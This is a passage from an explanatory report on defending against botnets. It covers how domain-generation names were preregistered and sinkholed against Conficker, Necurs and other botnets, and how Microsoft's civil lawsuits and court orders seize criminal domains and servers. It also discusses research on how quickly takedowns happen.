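| cfdkwfiapjrvsd | .org | Public Interest Registry (US) | Sinkholed under court order |
| cgwaulfcrjrovc | .info | Afilias (US) | Sinkholed under court order |
| pjxnwkenhreasx | .co.uk | Nominet (UK) | Flagged for manual review |
| nonjdaqcccpdqk | .ru | ccTLD.ru (Russia) | Registration blocked |

CryptoLocker could use 1,000 names a day, or 365,000 a year. The criminal needed to register only one of a given day's names and put a server behind it to send orders that day, so the defenders had to deal with all 1,000 names every day. If they missed just one name in 10,000, they would leave one open about every ten days. US courts ordered 20 internet providers to block the names as a second barrier.

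The scheme is weak because every infected computer carries a copy of the algorithm. An analyst who takes the malware apart can reproduce the calculation, enter a future date and get the domain names for that date. The criminal can escape by changing the algorithm, but must then get the new version onto the infected computers.

Defenders who have the list still need the registries to act on it. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* (2022) describes two options. A registry can reserve a name, which stops anyone from buying it. Reserving is quick and generally needs no court order, but it produces no information about victims or criminals. Or the registry can register the name and point it at a sinkhole. Many registries want a court order for that, because handing a name to police or another outsider closely resembles a legal seizure. Defenders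 can also combine the two, reserving most of the names and sinkholing a few.

To register the names on the list, generic registries need ICANN to waive two terms of their contracts, a ban on registering names for themselves and a fee for each name. Some of the names may already be registered, which defenders call a collision. Defenders then have to check whether the owner is a criminal or a business that happened to choose the same name.

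### Conficker, 2009

Defenders attempted this on an unprecedented scale against Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. The first version appeared in November 2008 and computed 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains. The second version, released in December, used eight top-level domains. Shortly before, the security company FireEye had tried to hold off another botnet, Srizbi, by registering its future names. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, FireEye could afford this for only about two weeks, and the criminals then regained control.

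By January 2009 another company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker names a day, at first with its own money. On 28 January it asked ICANN for help with the fees, according to *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello's (2010) account for ICANN. On 3 February, ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft, security researchers and three registry companies met in Atlanta and agreed that researchers would compute the daily lists and the registries would block the names. ICANN waived its fees, and most of the companies involved charged nothing. The Chinese registry also agreed to the plan. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that it took over names that already had owners, without checking them first.

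The defenders called themselves the Conficker Working Group. They pointed registered names at six sinkholes and stored the data at Georgia Tech, a university that competing security companies accepted as neutral. By 12 February they had registered every domain name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

The worm's author soon released a version that would compute 50,000 names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 top-level domains. Each infected computer would try only 500 of them, so a single name would reach about 1% of the machines on a given day, and the author would need about 69 names to reach half. That was still a tiny fraction of the 50,000, and the defenders had less than three weeks to organise the blocking.

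Most of the additional top-level domains were country codes, and ICANN had never tried to coordinate all of their registries in an emergency. It asked each registry to take a list of names, check which were already registered and block the rest, all without charge. The vast majority agreed. A few replied that their national law did not allow it, some wanted a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Piscitello notes that even a one-day wait for a court order can delay the response when the list changes daily.

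On 10 and 17 March the defenders also failed to register some names they should have, and infected computers used those names to download the new version. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one passage and three in another, and mainly blames human error. Many of the defenders were volunteers with other full-time jobs. In all, nearly a million computers upgraded, though some had done so before these mistakes.

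On 1 April the group blocked all the names, and nothing happened. About a week later the author updated the infected computers anyway. The new version could pass files directly from one computer to another, and the author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names had been a decoy.

Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had kept the botnet's author from gaining control of it. But the interviewees were 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the report's draft, so they were largely judging their own work. The report also notes that the botnet's author did not seem to have tried very hard to gain control. Members were much more critical of the clean-up, which some called an "absolute failure". At least five million computers remained infected.

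Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale, because criminals can always add more names and more top-level domains. ICANN created the Expedited Registry Security Request to make the next response easier. It lets registries for generic top-level domains ask to be excused from parts of their contracts in an emergency.

### Avalanche, 2016

Police dismantled the Avalanche fraud network in late 2016. Its malware used about 800,000 domains, and fewer than 1% of them already had owners, according to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network. That could still be several thousand domains. Seizing them all would have hurt innocent owners, but leaving even one with the criminals could have let them regain control.

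Shadowserver coordinated the work with country-code registries, many of which already trusted its reports. The procedure in a police operation like this depends on the type of registry. In principle, each generic registry files its own confidential request under ICANN's emergency procedure, which makes it hard for them to act together. If a country-code registry insists on a local court order, foreign police have to use mutual legal assistance, the slow official channel for requests between states.

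This preparation also makes the operation harder to keep secret, because registries, ICANN, response teams and sometimes courts in many countries need to know about it. Any leak gives the criminals time to change their algorithm.

Andromeda's operators kept control of their botnet for another year after the operation. Shadowserver counts Andromeda, which was very slow to clean up, as part of Avalanche.

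### Necurs, 2020

By the time of the Necurs operation, researchers had worked out the botnet's algorithms and seeds. They computed its possible domain names for the next 25 months and got 6.1 million, or about 8,000 a day, across 42 top-level domains. Only about 8% were under generic domains such as .com and almost all the rest were under country codes, so the defenders depended heavily on the 22 country-code registries that acted voluntarily.

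Microsoft's court order required the five US registries to redirect Necurs domains that were already registered, except those belonging to legitimate researchers. The registries also had to block new registrations of Necurs domains by anyone except Microsoft and its partners, who could register them to study the botnet.

Shortly before the operation, the defenders registered a selection of names for each of the botnet's six main parts, chosen so that every infected computer would try to contact at least one sinkhole each day. This took only around 1,000 registered names a year, out of almost three million possible ones. The registries had to keep the rest unavailable, but nobody had to buy them or run servers for them.

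Necurs also generated about 86,000 names ending in .bit, which no registry could block because .bit is outside the ordinary domain name system and keeps its records on a blockchain. Defenders could only stop computers from reaching those names in other ways, such as having internet providers block connections to known control servers.

The operation also came late. The number of infected addresses had been falling since 2016 and 2017, and another botnet, Emotet, had probably overtaken Necurs as the main distributor of other malware. Shadowserver published its account within days and mentioned no missed domain names like those of 2009, but it was too early to tell whether the blocking would hold for 25 months. Shadowserver also left open whether the criminals would rebuild.

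### The Registrar of Last Resort

After the CryptoLocker operation, Addis and Garrick asked what would happen when the court orders expired. Somebody has to renew the domain names, pay for them, answer complaints and decide when to give them up. Shadowserver created the Registrar of Last Resort to relieve the registries of this work.

Under the plan Addis presented in 2016, the registrar would notify the owner of any domain it took over, unless there was a legal ban or an urgent reason not to. Once the registrar holds a name, it can keep renewing the registration so the name doesn't go back on sale. It can also point the name at a sinkhole run by someone else, as it did with the Necurs names.

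Addis also proposed a committee to review which names the registrar should accept, another to handle complaints, and oversight by people without a conflict of interest. These safeguards are important because Shadowserver created the registrar and also uses sinkhole data in its own work. Someone outside the organization should be able to question whether a name belongs in quarantine.

The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network reports that some registries prefer to register the names themselves instead of using the service, for administrative and cost reasons. The network wants defenders to decide at the start how long they will keep the names and who will pay, so that registries don't end up holding them indefinitely.

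### What happened to the names that defenders seized

Alowaisheq and colleagues investigated how long defenders keep domain names. They collected about 466,000 domains from eight public blocklists and 607,000 that had led to a known sinkhole. They found the sinkholes by reading court orders and security reports and by searching registration records for contact details, such as an FBI email address.

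The study then traced the domains through six years of passive DNS data, which stores the answers name servers gave to past look-ups. A domain on hold gives no answer, so the study used old registration records to find domains on hold. These records covered only about 55% of the domains, so it probably missed many.

The researchers identified 625,692 seized domains. Defenders had sinkholed 608,557 of them, about 64% before criminals had ever used them. Nearly all of the domains seized this early had generated names. Most of the sinkholing in the study was therefore done in advance, as it was against Conficker and Necurs.

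On average, defenders kept a domain for about two years. Microsoft kept its domains for three years, while registrars kept theirs for one. Alowaisheq and colleagues suggest that Microsoft and the FBI could hold domains longer because they had strong evidence for the courts and may not have had to pay registration fees.

Many of the names later went back on sale. Between October 2017 and May 2018, the researchers checked with a registrar twice a week to see which names were available. They found that 56% of all the domains seized over the six years had been released, including 7,148 (14%) of those that defenders had taken in the previous ten months. Fewer than 20% of the seized .org names were available, probably because the .org registry holds such names until a court decides otherwise.

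These percentages overstate the danger somewhat. About half of the released domains were generated names, and a name that infected computers look for on only one day is of little use to criminals afterwards. A fixed control domain or an illegal shop's domain is more useful to them, because infected computers or customers may keep coming back to it.

The researchers confirmed two cases in which a released domain returned to its old use or owners. One was an illegal online pharmacy that authorities and registrars took down three times. The other belonged to a hacker group, and people claiming to be that group bought it back. There may well have been more cases, because the search relied on archived web pages, which existed for only 28 of the 133 suspicious domains.

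The defenders' own systems were also at fault. The Conficker Working Group had pointed many Conficker domain names at three name servers, and in February 2011 it let the domains of those servers expire. Other people bought them while up to 88,392 Conficker names still depended on them. In July 2018, 29,677 names still did. Conficker only accepts code signed with its author's key, so the buyers could not simply take over the botnet, but they could see which computers were contacting those names and so find machines that were probably still infected. One buyer may have been a university researcher. It is unclear what the others did with the traffic.

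The second fault involved a domain that the FBI had seized from a site for stolen payment cards. The FBI had managed the domain through an Amazon account that was later closed, but the registry's entry still pointed to Amazon's name servers. The researchers repeatedly set up the same domain in their own Amazon account until Amazon assigned them one of those servers. They could then send visitors to their own web server. They reported the problem to the FBI and got no reply, but the .org registry put the domain on hold in October 2018.

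No industry-wide rule sets how long defenders must keep a seized domain or how they should release it. Alowaisheq and colleagues recommend measuring a control domain's traffic and releasing the domain only once infected computers have stopped contacting it. They also recommend never releasing domains used for the most serious crimes, such as child abuse.

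## How does a company get a court to hand over criminal infrastructure?

Many registries want a court order before they hand a domain name to an outsider. In the United States, a company can get an order by suing the people who use the domain, even if it doesn't know who they are. Microsoft first did this in February 2010, against a spam botnet called Waledac. It has since brought dozens of similar cases. The one it filed in May 2026 against a group it calls Fox Tempest shows most of the steps.

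Fox Tempest sold digital signatures for malware. Windows is more likely to trust a program signed by a verified publisher. Microsoft's Artifact Signing service checks publishers' identities and issues the certificates they need. Fox Tempest obtained certificates under false identities and used them to sign other criminals' files. It charged between $5,000 and $9,500, with faster access for those who paid more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, hid signed malware in fake Microsoft Teams installers.

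### Why a company can sue over a crime

Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but several US laws against hacking and fraud also let victims sue. The company has to show that the defendants injured it, and not just the public. Microsoft sued four unnamed defendants. It alleged that two of them had created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts and sold the resulting certificates to the other two and to other criminals. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*, a lawyer's summary of the ruling, lists six claims:

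| Claim | What Microsoft generally has to show | Facts in the case that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access to computers without permission, usually with losses of at least $5,000 in a year | False accounts opened the signing service to criminals |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Use of its trademarks in a way likely to confuse people | Fake Microsoft Teams installers |
| RICO (racketeering) | A group that committed a pattern of crimes, such as wire fraud, and injured Microsoft's business or property | Sellers and buyers of certificates worked together |
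| Breach of contract | An agreement that the defendants broke | They opened accounts with forged identity documents |
| Trespass to chattels | Deliberate interference with its movable property, including computers | They misused its signing system |
| Unjust enrichment | Profit that the defendants unfairly made at its expense | They sold access to the certificates |

In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a judgment against the Necurs botnet, the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York found that the botnet's malware altered Windows while leaving Microsoft's name on it, and concluded that this made Windows a "counterfeit product". On that reasoning, Microsoft can bring a trademark claim over malware that damages Windows even if the criminals never imitate a Microsoft website.

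RICO, a 1970 law written for organised crime, lets a plaintiff treat people with different jobs as one enterprise. Fox Tempest could therefore be part of such an enterprise without carrying out a ransomware attack itself. Other companies can use the same laws. In 2025 Google sued the unnamed operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, under the computer-fraud and racketeering laws, according to the *Preliminary Injunction Order* issued by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York.

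### From test purchase to sealed complaint

Before it sues, the company has to connect the crime to particular domains and servers. Microsoft's investigators used false identities to talk to a seller working for Fox Tempest. In February and March 2026, Microsoft worked with a "cooperative source" to buy and test the service, according to court documents described by The Hacker News (2026). A test purchase is strong evidence because a witness can swear that they paid for the service and saw what it did.

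Microsoft had already tried to stop Fox Tempest without a court. In October 2025 it revoked more than 200 certificates. But each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, so the group constantly needed new ones anyway, and it had hundreds of accounts for getting them. As Microsoft closed accounts and tightened its checks, the group moved in February 2026 to virtual machines (rented computers that exist only as software) at Cloudzy, a hosting provider in Dubai, where customers could upload malware and get it back signed. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) adds that the group also tried to switch to another company's signing service.

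Microsoft could revoke certificates because it ran the signing service. It couldn't switch off the machines at Cloudzy or take away the group's website, signspace.cloud, whose domain was registered through GoDaddy. The court later cited the failed revocations as a reason to order the domain seized and the machines preserved.

Microsoft filed its complaint on 5 May 2026 under seal, which kept it out of the public record. When a plaintiff doesn't know the defendants' names, it calls them "John Does" and describes what they did. A seal can be useful even when the plaintiff knows the names. In its *Complaint* against Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, Microsoft named three people in Vietnam and still asked for a seal.

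The filings listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the official notice of a later case against two kinds of malware, show what else a plaintiff may request at the start. On 10 June 2026, Microsoft applied to seal the case, serve the defendants electronically and begin discovery early. Discovery lets a party demand documents from others, which here can reveal who paid for a domain or server. In a case about stolen access to Microsoft's AI services, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* replaced some of the John Does with four named people and left seven defendants unidentified.

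### The emergency order

The company next asks for a temporary restraining order. Courts normally hear both sides before issuing an order. *DNS Abuse*, a slide presentation from a 2011 ICANN meeting, explains that botnet cases are different because notifying the defendants, which is their right, gives them time to move the botnet and destroy evidence.

Federal courts can therefore issue an order without notifying the defendants first, under strict conditions. The company must present sworn facts that clearly show it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the defendants can be heard. Its lawyer must explain in writing why the court shouldn't require notice. Harm is "irreparable" if money paid later wouldn't make up for it. This is fairly easy to show when the defendants are anonymous criminals who are infecting more computers every day and are unlikely ever to pay damages.

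Judges often decide these requests quickly. In the Waledac case, Judge Leonie Brinkema held a private hearing and issued her order on the day Microsoft sued, according to the ABA Journal. The Fox Tempest order took three days, and the Amadey–StealC order took one. But an order made without notice to the defendants expires after at most 14 days unless the court extends it for a good reason or the defendants agree to an extension.

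The terms of the court order depend on what the company needs. In a 2021 case, criminals had registered domains almost identical to those of Microsoft's customers, swapping some characters for similar ones. The court told registrars to suspend the domains and stop anyone from accessing, changing or transferring them until their registrations expired, according to JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021). In other cases, the court has transferred the domains to Microsoft, which can then point them at a sinkhole.

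The company delivers the order to the registries, registrars and hosting providers while the case is still secret, and ideally they all act at once. Microsoft redirected Fox Tempest's domains to its own sinkhole and, with Cloudzy's help, disabled hundreds of virtual machines.

### Why companies that did nothing wrong must obey

An injunction normally binds only the defendants and anyone who knowingly helps them, so it doesn't cover a registry that sold a domain name in good faith. To bind registries too, Microsoft relies partly on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective.

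The Supreme Court interpreted that law broadly in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* in 1977. It held that a court may give orders to people who are not part of the case and have done nothing wrong, if they are in a position to frustrate the court's decision and the burden on them is reasonable. A registry fits this description well because it can change a domain's entry with little effort, and if it doesn't, the criminals keep the domain.

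The Necurs order shows how a court can limit that burden. It required four registries to keep the botnet's future domain names out of use by "reasonable steps" that suited their own systems, and it let Verisign, the registry for .com, choose its own method. The order also refers to a stipulation, or formal agreement, so the companies had probably negotiated these terms. An order can also protect a registry. A customer might sue if the registry suspended its domain just because Microsoft asked, but with an order the registry can show that a judge required the suspension.

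A US court can enforce such an order only against companies within its reach. Verisign, which runs .com, is based in northern Virginia, and Microsoft has filed many of its cases, including Waledac, at the federal court there. If someone in Moscow buys a .com name from a Russian registrar, Verisign can still disable it. The Russian registry that runs .ru has no such connection to the United States. Defenders can only ask it for help, as they asked other countries' registries for help against Necurs.

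The court could reach Fox Tempest's .cloud domain because GoDaddy, which sold the name, is American, even though an Italian company runs .cloud. Cloudzy's machines were harder to reach because the company is in Dubai. The injunction named Cloudzy anyway, and the company cooperated. If it had refused, the court could have found it in contempt, but a fine has little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

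When cooperation looks uncertain, the company can sue where the servers are. In January 2026 Microsoft took legal action against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to fraudsters for as little as $24 a month. It obtained one court order in Florida and another in the United Kingdom, because a British provider hosted the servers. RedVDS was also linked to more than 7,500 British victims. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* called the British case the first major legal action outside the United States by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. This approach worked against RedVDS, but a group that spreads its servers over ten countries could force Microsoft to hire lawyers in all ten.

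### Notice and the preliminary injunction

Once the company has the domains, it asks the court to unseal the case and tries to notify the defendants. It usually has no reliable postal address for them, but it may have the email address they used to buy a domain or rent a server. With the court's permission, it emails them the papers and publishes them on a website. The US Constitution requires a method of notice reasonably likely to reach the defendants, but not proof that they read the papers. The Necurs court found that email and a public website were enough.

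The defendants can then oppose a preliminary injunction, which replaces the emergency order and normally lasts until the case ends. To get the injunction, the company must show that it will probably win the case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that this harm outweighs any hardship to the defendants, and that the injunction serves the public interest.

On 22 May 2026, 14 days after the emergency order, the court granted in full the injunction Microsoft had requested against Fox Tempest. It found that Microsoft would probably succeed on its claims and that the scheme would irreparably harm Microsoft's reputation, its customers and the public. The injunction barred the defendants from using Artifact Signing, selling fraudulent certificates, signing malware or using Microsoft's trademarks. The court also ordered GoDaddy and Cloudzy to keep the defendants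 from controlling the domain.

Criminals are likely to ignore the instructions addressed to them, but an injunction can also require other companies to act. Microsoft won a similar injunction against Strontium, a Russian state-affiliated hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. It required US registries to transfer the group's domains to Microsoft, which they could do without Russia's consent. SC Magazine suggested that the injunction might be "largely symbolic" because Russia had shown little interest in stopping, and that is probably true of its ban on hacking.

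### Judgment by default

The defendants usually don't reply. The Amadey–StealC notice gave the defendants in that case 21 days to answer before Microsoft could seek a default judgment, a judgment against someone who fails to defend the case. The court then generally accepts the company's factual claims as true, apart from the amount of any damages, but it still has to decide whether the alleged conduct broke the law. To make the injunction permanent, the company must again show irreparable harm and explain why money would not be enough.

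In federal court, a magistrate judge often examines the request and recommends a decision, which a district judge then reviews. *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* (Prince, 2010) reports that a magistrate judge recommended judgment against Waledac's operators on 3 September 2010 and gave them 14 days to object. The court made the decision final on 27 October and transferred the domains to Microsoft, according to a note added to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010).

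The Necurs case took much longer. Microsoft got its emergency order on 5 March 2020 and a preliminary injunction on 31 March, but the final judgment came only in September 2021. The delay did little harm because the preliminary injunction stayed in force. The final order gave Microsoft the seized domain permanently and required registries to block the domain names the botnet generated for another 25 months.

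### When the defendants get new domains

A court order that lists domains doesn't cover one the criminals buy the following week. In August 2016, in a case brought by Microsoft, a court disabled the known domains of the hacking group Strontium, also called Fancy Bear, but the group put new ones into use. The court amended its injunction to cover those, and the group again ignored it, according to World IP Review's *Microsoft seeks permanent injunction against Fancy Bear*. Each time the group bought another domain, Microsoft had to go back to the judge with new evidence.

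Asking for a supplementary injunction works well enough when defendants move to a new domain only once or twice. The Storm-1152 defendants reopened their marketplace for fake accounts at a new domain, in breach of the first injunction. Microsoft's law firm announced in July 2024 that the court had issued a supplementary injunction and that Microsoft had seized the new domain (Cahill, 2024).

For more persistent groups, the court can appoint a monitor. Federal procedure lets a judge assign certain tasks to an outside person, called a master, when no judge can deal with them quickly enough. A master must be impartial in much the same way as a judge, and the parties can ask the judge to review the master's decisions. A court monitor does this kind of work. When Microsoft brings evidence about a new domain, the monitor decides whether the existing injunction covers it. If so, Microsoft can seize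 the domain.

The evidence for a new domain can be much narrower than in the original case because the court has already decided that the group is breaking the law. Microsoft mainly needs to connect the domain to the group and to the activities the court has banned, for example by showing that it runs on the same servers as earlier domains or imitates the same Microsoft login page.

According to Microsoft, monitors have served for very different lengths of time. The Strontium case began in 2016 and had a monitor until March 2025. A case against Barium, a Chinese hacking group, began in October 2017 and had a monitor until November 2018. A case against Nickel, another Chinese group, began in December 2021 and had a monitor until June 2025. Microsoft also mentions monitors in cases against two Iranian groups and one North Korean group.

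Nearly all of these cases concern state-backed spies, who are likely to keep replacing their domains because their governments want them to continue and police have little hope of arresting them. The main exception is the case over criminal copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool. New servers keep appearing in that case because so many different criminals use the copies.

Microsoft's history of its cases doesn't name any of the monitors or say how many domains they approved or refused. The number of refusals would be especially useful, since a monitor who never refused anything might not be much of a check. Payment is also a problem, because the parties normally pay a master's fees, and if the defendants never appear, only Microsoft is left to pay.

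### From a single botnet to a supply chain

The Waledac order was fairly simple and cut off 277 domains through the .com registry, according to Tim Cranton of Microsoft. A year later, Microsoft used civil orders to seize the servers of the spam botnet Rustock from several hosting companies, with help from US marshals. It has sometimes put pressure on the companies providing the infrastructure, too. In its 2012 case against the Nitol botnet, it settled with the operator of 3322.org, a Chinese service whose subdomains spread hundreds of kinds of malware.

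More recent cases target services that many criminals share. RedVDS rented out computers and Fox Tempest sold signatures, so closing either one affected many customers. Suing a shared service is also efficient, because a lawsuit costs Microsoft about the same however many gangs the defendants supply.

In June 2026 Microsoft filed one lawsuit over two malware products. Amadey gives criminals access to a computer, and StealC steals the passwords on it. Different criminals developed them, but Microsoft found that both relied on the same infrastructure, so it used racketeering law to treat them as one conspiracy. This way one order can cover both products, and the defendants can't use a surviving one to rebuild the other. The action disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI*.

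The legal argument is less secure. A racketeering enterprise needs a common purpose and some relationship between its members, and a conspiracy needs an agreement. Microsoft concedes in its announcement that the people behind such tools "may never interact directly". That doesn't defeat the claim, because conspirators don't all have to know one another. But two criminals who rent from the same supplier are not necessarily partners, any more than two shops with the same landlord are. If the defendants hired a lawyer, the lawyer would certainly raise this point.

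### Can a case be fair with only one side in court?

People noticed this problem from the start. The domain-industry website TheDomains stressed in *Microsoft Gets Hundreds Of Domains Shut Down By A Federal Court* (2010) that the Waledac order was secret and that the owners had heard nothing before their domains stopped working. The owners had until 8 March, two weeks after the order, to contest it.

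Defenders of the procedure can reply that the secrecy is temporary. A defendant can ask the court to cancel an emergency order on two days' notice. The company may have to provide money as security, which the court can use to compensate anyone wrongly restrained. When only one side is present, professional rules require its lawyer to tell the judge about important facts that hurt its case. A secret first step is also not unique to private lawsuits, since police get search warrants without warning the suspect.

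These protections help only if someone uses them in time. Microsoft unsealed the Fox Tempest case on 19 May, three days before the court granted the preliminary injunction. In the Amadey–StealC case, the injunction came 13 days after the public notice, while the defendants still had eight days to answer the complaint. Such short notice hardly matters to a criminal who never intended to appear, but a small foreign business whose domain was listed by mistake would have had to find a US lawyer very quickly.

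The defendants' absence also means that nobody tests the company's legal arguments. In the Necurs case, the court based its permanent injunction on Microsoft's draft, and the district judge reviewed the magistrate judge's work only for "clear error" because nobody had objected. Microsoft can cite the result in its next case. A court found in this way that infected Windows is a counterfeit product, with no opponent to argue that trademark law was never meant for malware.

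It is hard to feel sorry for the defendants. Fox Tempest's seller complained to Microsoft's undercover investigators about the trouble the takedown had caused, so the group evidently knew about it and could have looked for the court papers. Judges also don't approve every request. The Necurs court granted Microsoft a default judgment on only five of its claims. Still, when a case relies on a new legal theory, such as the joint conspiracy in Amadey–StealC, a judge could ask an independent lawyer to argue the defendants' side after the seizure, which would cost little and would not warn the criminals.

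A third complaint is that a private company is doing the work of the police. Microsoft chooses the targets, makes undercover purchases, seizes property and receives the traffic from infected computers. Constitutional limits on searches mostly apply to the government, and the company doesn't answer to voters. In a criminal prosecution, a defendant who was caught would at least get a trial and, if necessary, a free lawyer. Neither is likely in a civil case that ends in a default judgment.

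The realistic alternative to a lawsuit is often a request that no judge sees. When Spamhaus lists a network or a registrar suspends a domain after an abuse report, they usually do so without sworn evidence or a public record. A lawsuit provides both, even if the record stays secret for the first few weeks. Microsoft also passes evidence to the police, and in the Fox Tempest case it is working with the FBI and Europol to identify the operators. For servers that only control malware, judicial approval is a reasonable safeguard.

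It is a weaker one when the order affects people uninvolved in the crime, as in 2014, when Microsoft took over domains of the internet company No-IP and cut off many of its legitimate customers. The Necurs order carried a smaller risk of this kind. If someone had already registered one of the botnet's millions of generated names, the registries had to treat it as a criminal domain "unless otherwise instructed by Microsoft or its delegates". An innocent owner could still go to the judge, but Microsoft would decide first whether to make an exception.

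## How fast do defenders move, and do the operators come back?

Published takedown times range from six minutes to several years, mostly because they measure different steps. Some start when a defender detects the abuse, some when a provider receives a report, and others when an investigation begins. A short time for one step therefore doesn't mean the whole takedown was fast.

### Four clocks

Outsiders rarely know when a criminal group started using a domain, so researchers usually count from its registration date. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 phishing domains from blocklists covering July 2021 to October 2024. They judged that criminals had registered about two-thirds of the domains for phishing and had hacked the rest. For the domains criminals registered, the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days,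 but the average was 206.

These figures probably exaggerate how long the abuse went unnoticed. A criminal can buy a name and leave it unused for weeks. The study also treated a name with no English word in it as a sign of criminal registration, so it may have included old, hacked websites with names in other languages. Hacked websites can also skew the comparison between brands, because they may have existed for years before anyone attacked them. They made up nearly half of the domains imitating Microsoft, for which the median was 440 days, but only a tenth of those imitating the US Postal Service, for which it was 1.4 days.

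The time from detection to report is harder to find in the research. The delay between blocklists gives some idea of it, because a defender who relies on a slow list can't report a domain until it appears there. Most of the domains in the study came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. Four other lists typically added the same domains 2.3 to 4.4 days later, and two took much longer. The researchers started collecting those other lists in May 2024, almost three years after the association's list, which may have lengthened some of the measured delays.

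Defenders most often quote the time from report to removal, which is the only figure that the registrar or hosting provider receiving the report fully controls. URLhaus's 2018 average for this step was about three days.

The time from the start of an investigation to a court order is usually the longest. Companies seldom say when they opened a case, so the gaps in this table are minimums:

| Case | Earliest dated step | Court order or seizure | Gap |
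|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot (botnet) | None given; Microsoft mentions "years" of study | Order on 6 October 2020 | Years |
| Fox Tempest (malware signing) | October 2025: Microsoft revokes over 200 certificates | Emergency order on 8 May 2026 | About 7 months |
| Tycoon 2FA (phishing service) | November 2025: Trend Micro identifies the likely developer | Domains seized on 4 March 2026 | About 4 months |

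The Tycoon 2FA date comes from Computer Weekly's *Tycoon2FA phishing platform dismantled in major operation*, in which a Trend Micro researcher said his team had already spent months mapping the service. Judges cause very little of these delays. The Fox Tempest order came three days after Microsoft filed its complaint, so an instant decision would have shortened that case by less than 2%.

### An hour or eleven days?

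Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other about how long phishing domains survive after detection. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study coordinated by ICANN, found an average of about an hour, while Lim and colleagues found an average of 11.5 days.

INFERMAL collected domains from three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. It checked each domain 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour after it was blocklisted, then less often over the following month. It stopped timing a domain when the name no longer worked or the registrar or registry had put it on hold. It also reported 768 of the domains to their registrars, contacting 22 of the 31 registrars in the study.

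The reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and about 17 hours at most, compared with 61 minutes and nearly 18 hours for the unreported ones. Removal times varied much more between registrars. Three of those that received reports typically removed domains within minutes, while another took a median of nearly four and a half hours.

Every domain in the comparison was already on a public blocklist, and Nosyk and colleagues suggest that registrars subscribe to such lists or that other people were reporting the same domains. The experiment therefore tested whether one more report helps when a registrar probably already knows about the domain. It provides little evidence about domains that only one defender has noticed, so it doesn't show that abuse reports are ineffective in general.

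The INFERMAL average also leaves out the slowest cases, because it excludes every malicious domain that stayed up for longer than a month. To avoid counting hacked websites, the researchers sensibly included only domains registered within the previous 90 days and disabled by a registrar or registry within a month.

Lim and colleagues included older domain names and hacked websites. They measured the time from a name's detection to the last day it appeared in its registry's zone file, which lists the working names under a top-level domain. Most registries of generic top-level domains share this file once a day, so they couldn't distinguish a name that lasted one hour from one that lasted twenty.

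A few long-lived domains can also raise an average a lot. Suppose 19 out of 20 domains disappear within an hour and the last one survives for 230 days. The average is about 11.5 days, but a study that drops any domain still working after a month would report an average of less than an hour. Both 2025 results can therefore be correct, although the real distribution is certainly less extreme than this example.

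The overall average of 11.5 days is lower than the study's separate averages for three kinds of criminal domain: 14.8 days for random-looking names, 19.9 days for names containing a brand, and 23 days for names that closely resemble a real one. The remaining domains must therefore have disappeared faster. That is odd, because many of them were hacked websites, whose owners would normally want to keep their names. The study doesn't explain this, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number.

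Some domains disappear too quickly for either study to time them. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) looked for names that had received a security certificate, which websites need for encrypted connections, but had never appeared in a daily zone file. It confirmed 42,358 over three months, and more than half were gone within six hours of registration. Two large registrars told the researchers that when they remove names this early, the reason is almost always abuse, an account suspension or payment fraud.

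Only 5% of these short-lived domains reached a blocklist, and 94% of those were listed after the registrar had deleted them. Measuring removal time from the date of blocklisting leaves out any domain deleted before it was listed. The study also missed many short-lived domains. The Dutch registry's records showed 334 that were registered and deleted between two daily lists, and the study's method had found only 99 of them. Still, short-lived domains made up about 1% of the new registrations the method detected, so they explain only a small part of the difference between an hour and 11.5 days.

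A 2020 study by Oest and colleagues, which Sommese and colleagues cite, found that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Removing a domain an hour after detection can therefore prevent a good deal of harm if detection was quick, whereas after 11.5 days most victims have already entered their passwords.

### TrickBot, October 2020

The operation against TrickBot shows how fast defenders can work when they have prepared for years and have a deadline. TrickBot began in 2016 as malware that stole bank logins. By 2020 its Russian-speaking operators were renting it to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware. Bajak (2020), in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*, put TrickBot's size at more than a million computers. Microsoft wanted to disable it before the US presidential election on 3 November, because ransomware could have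 disrupted voter registration or the reporting of results.

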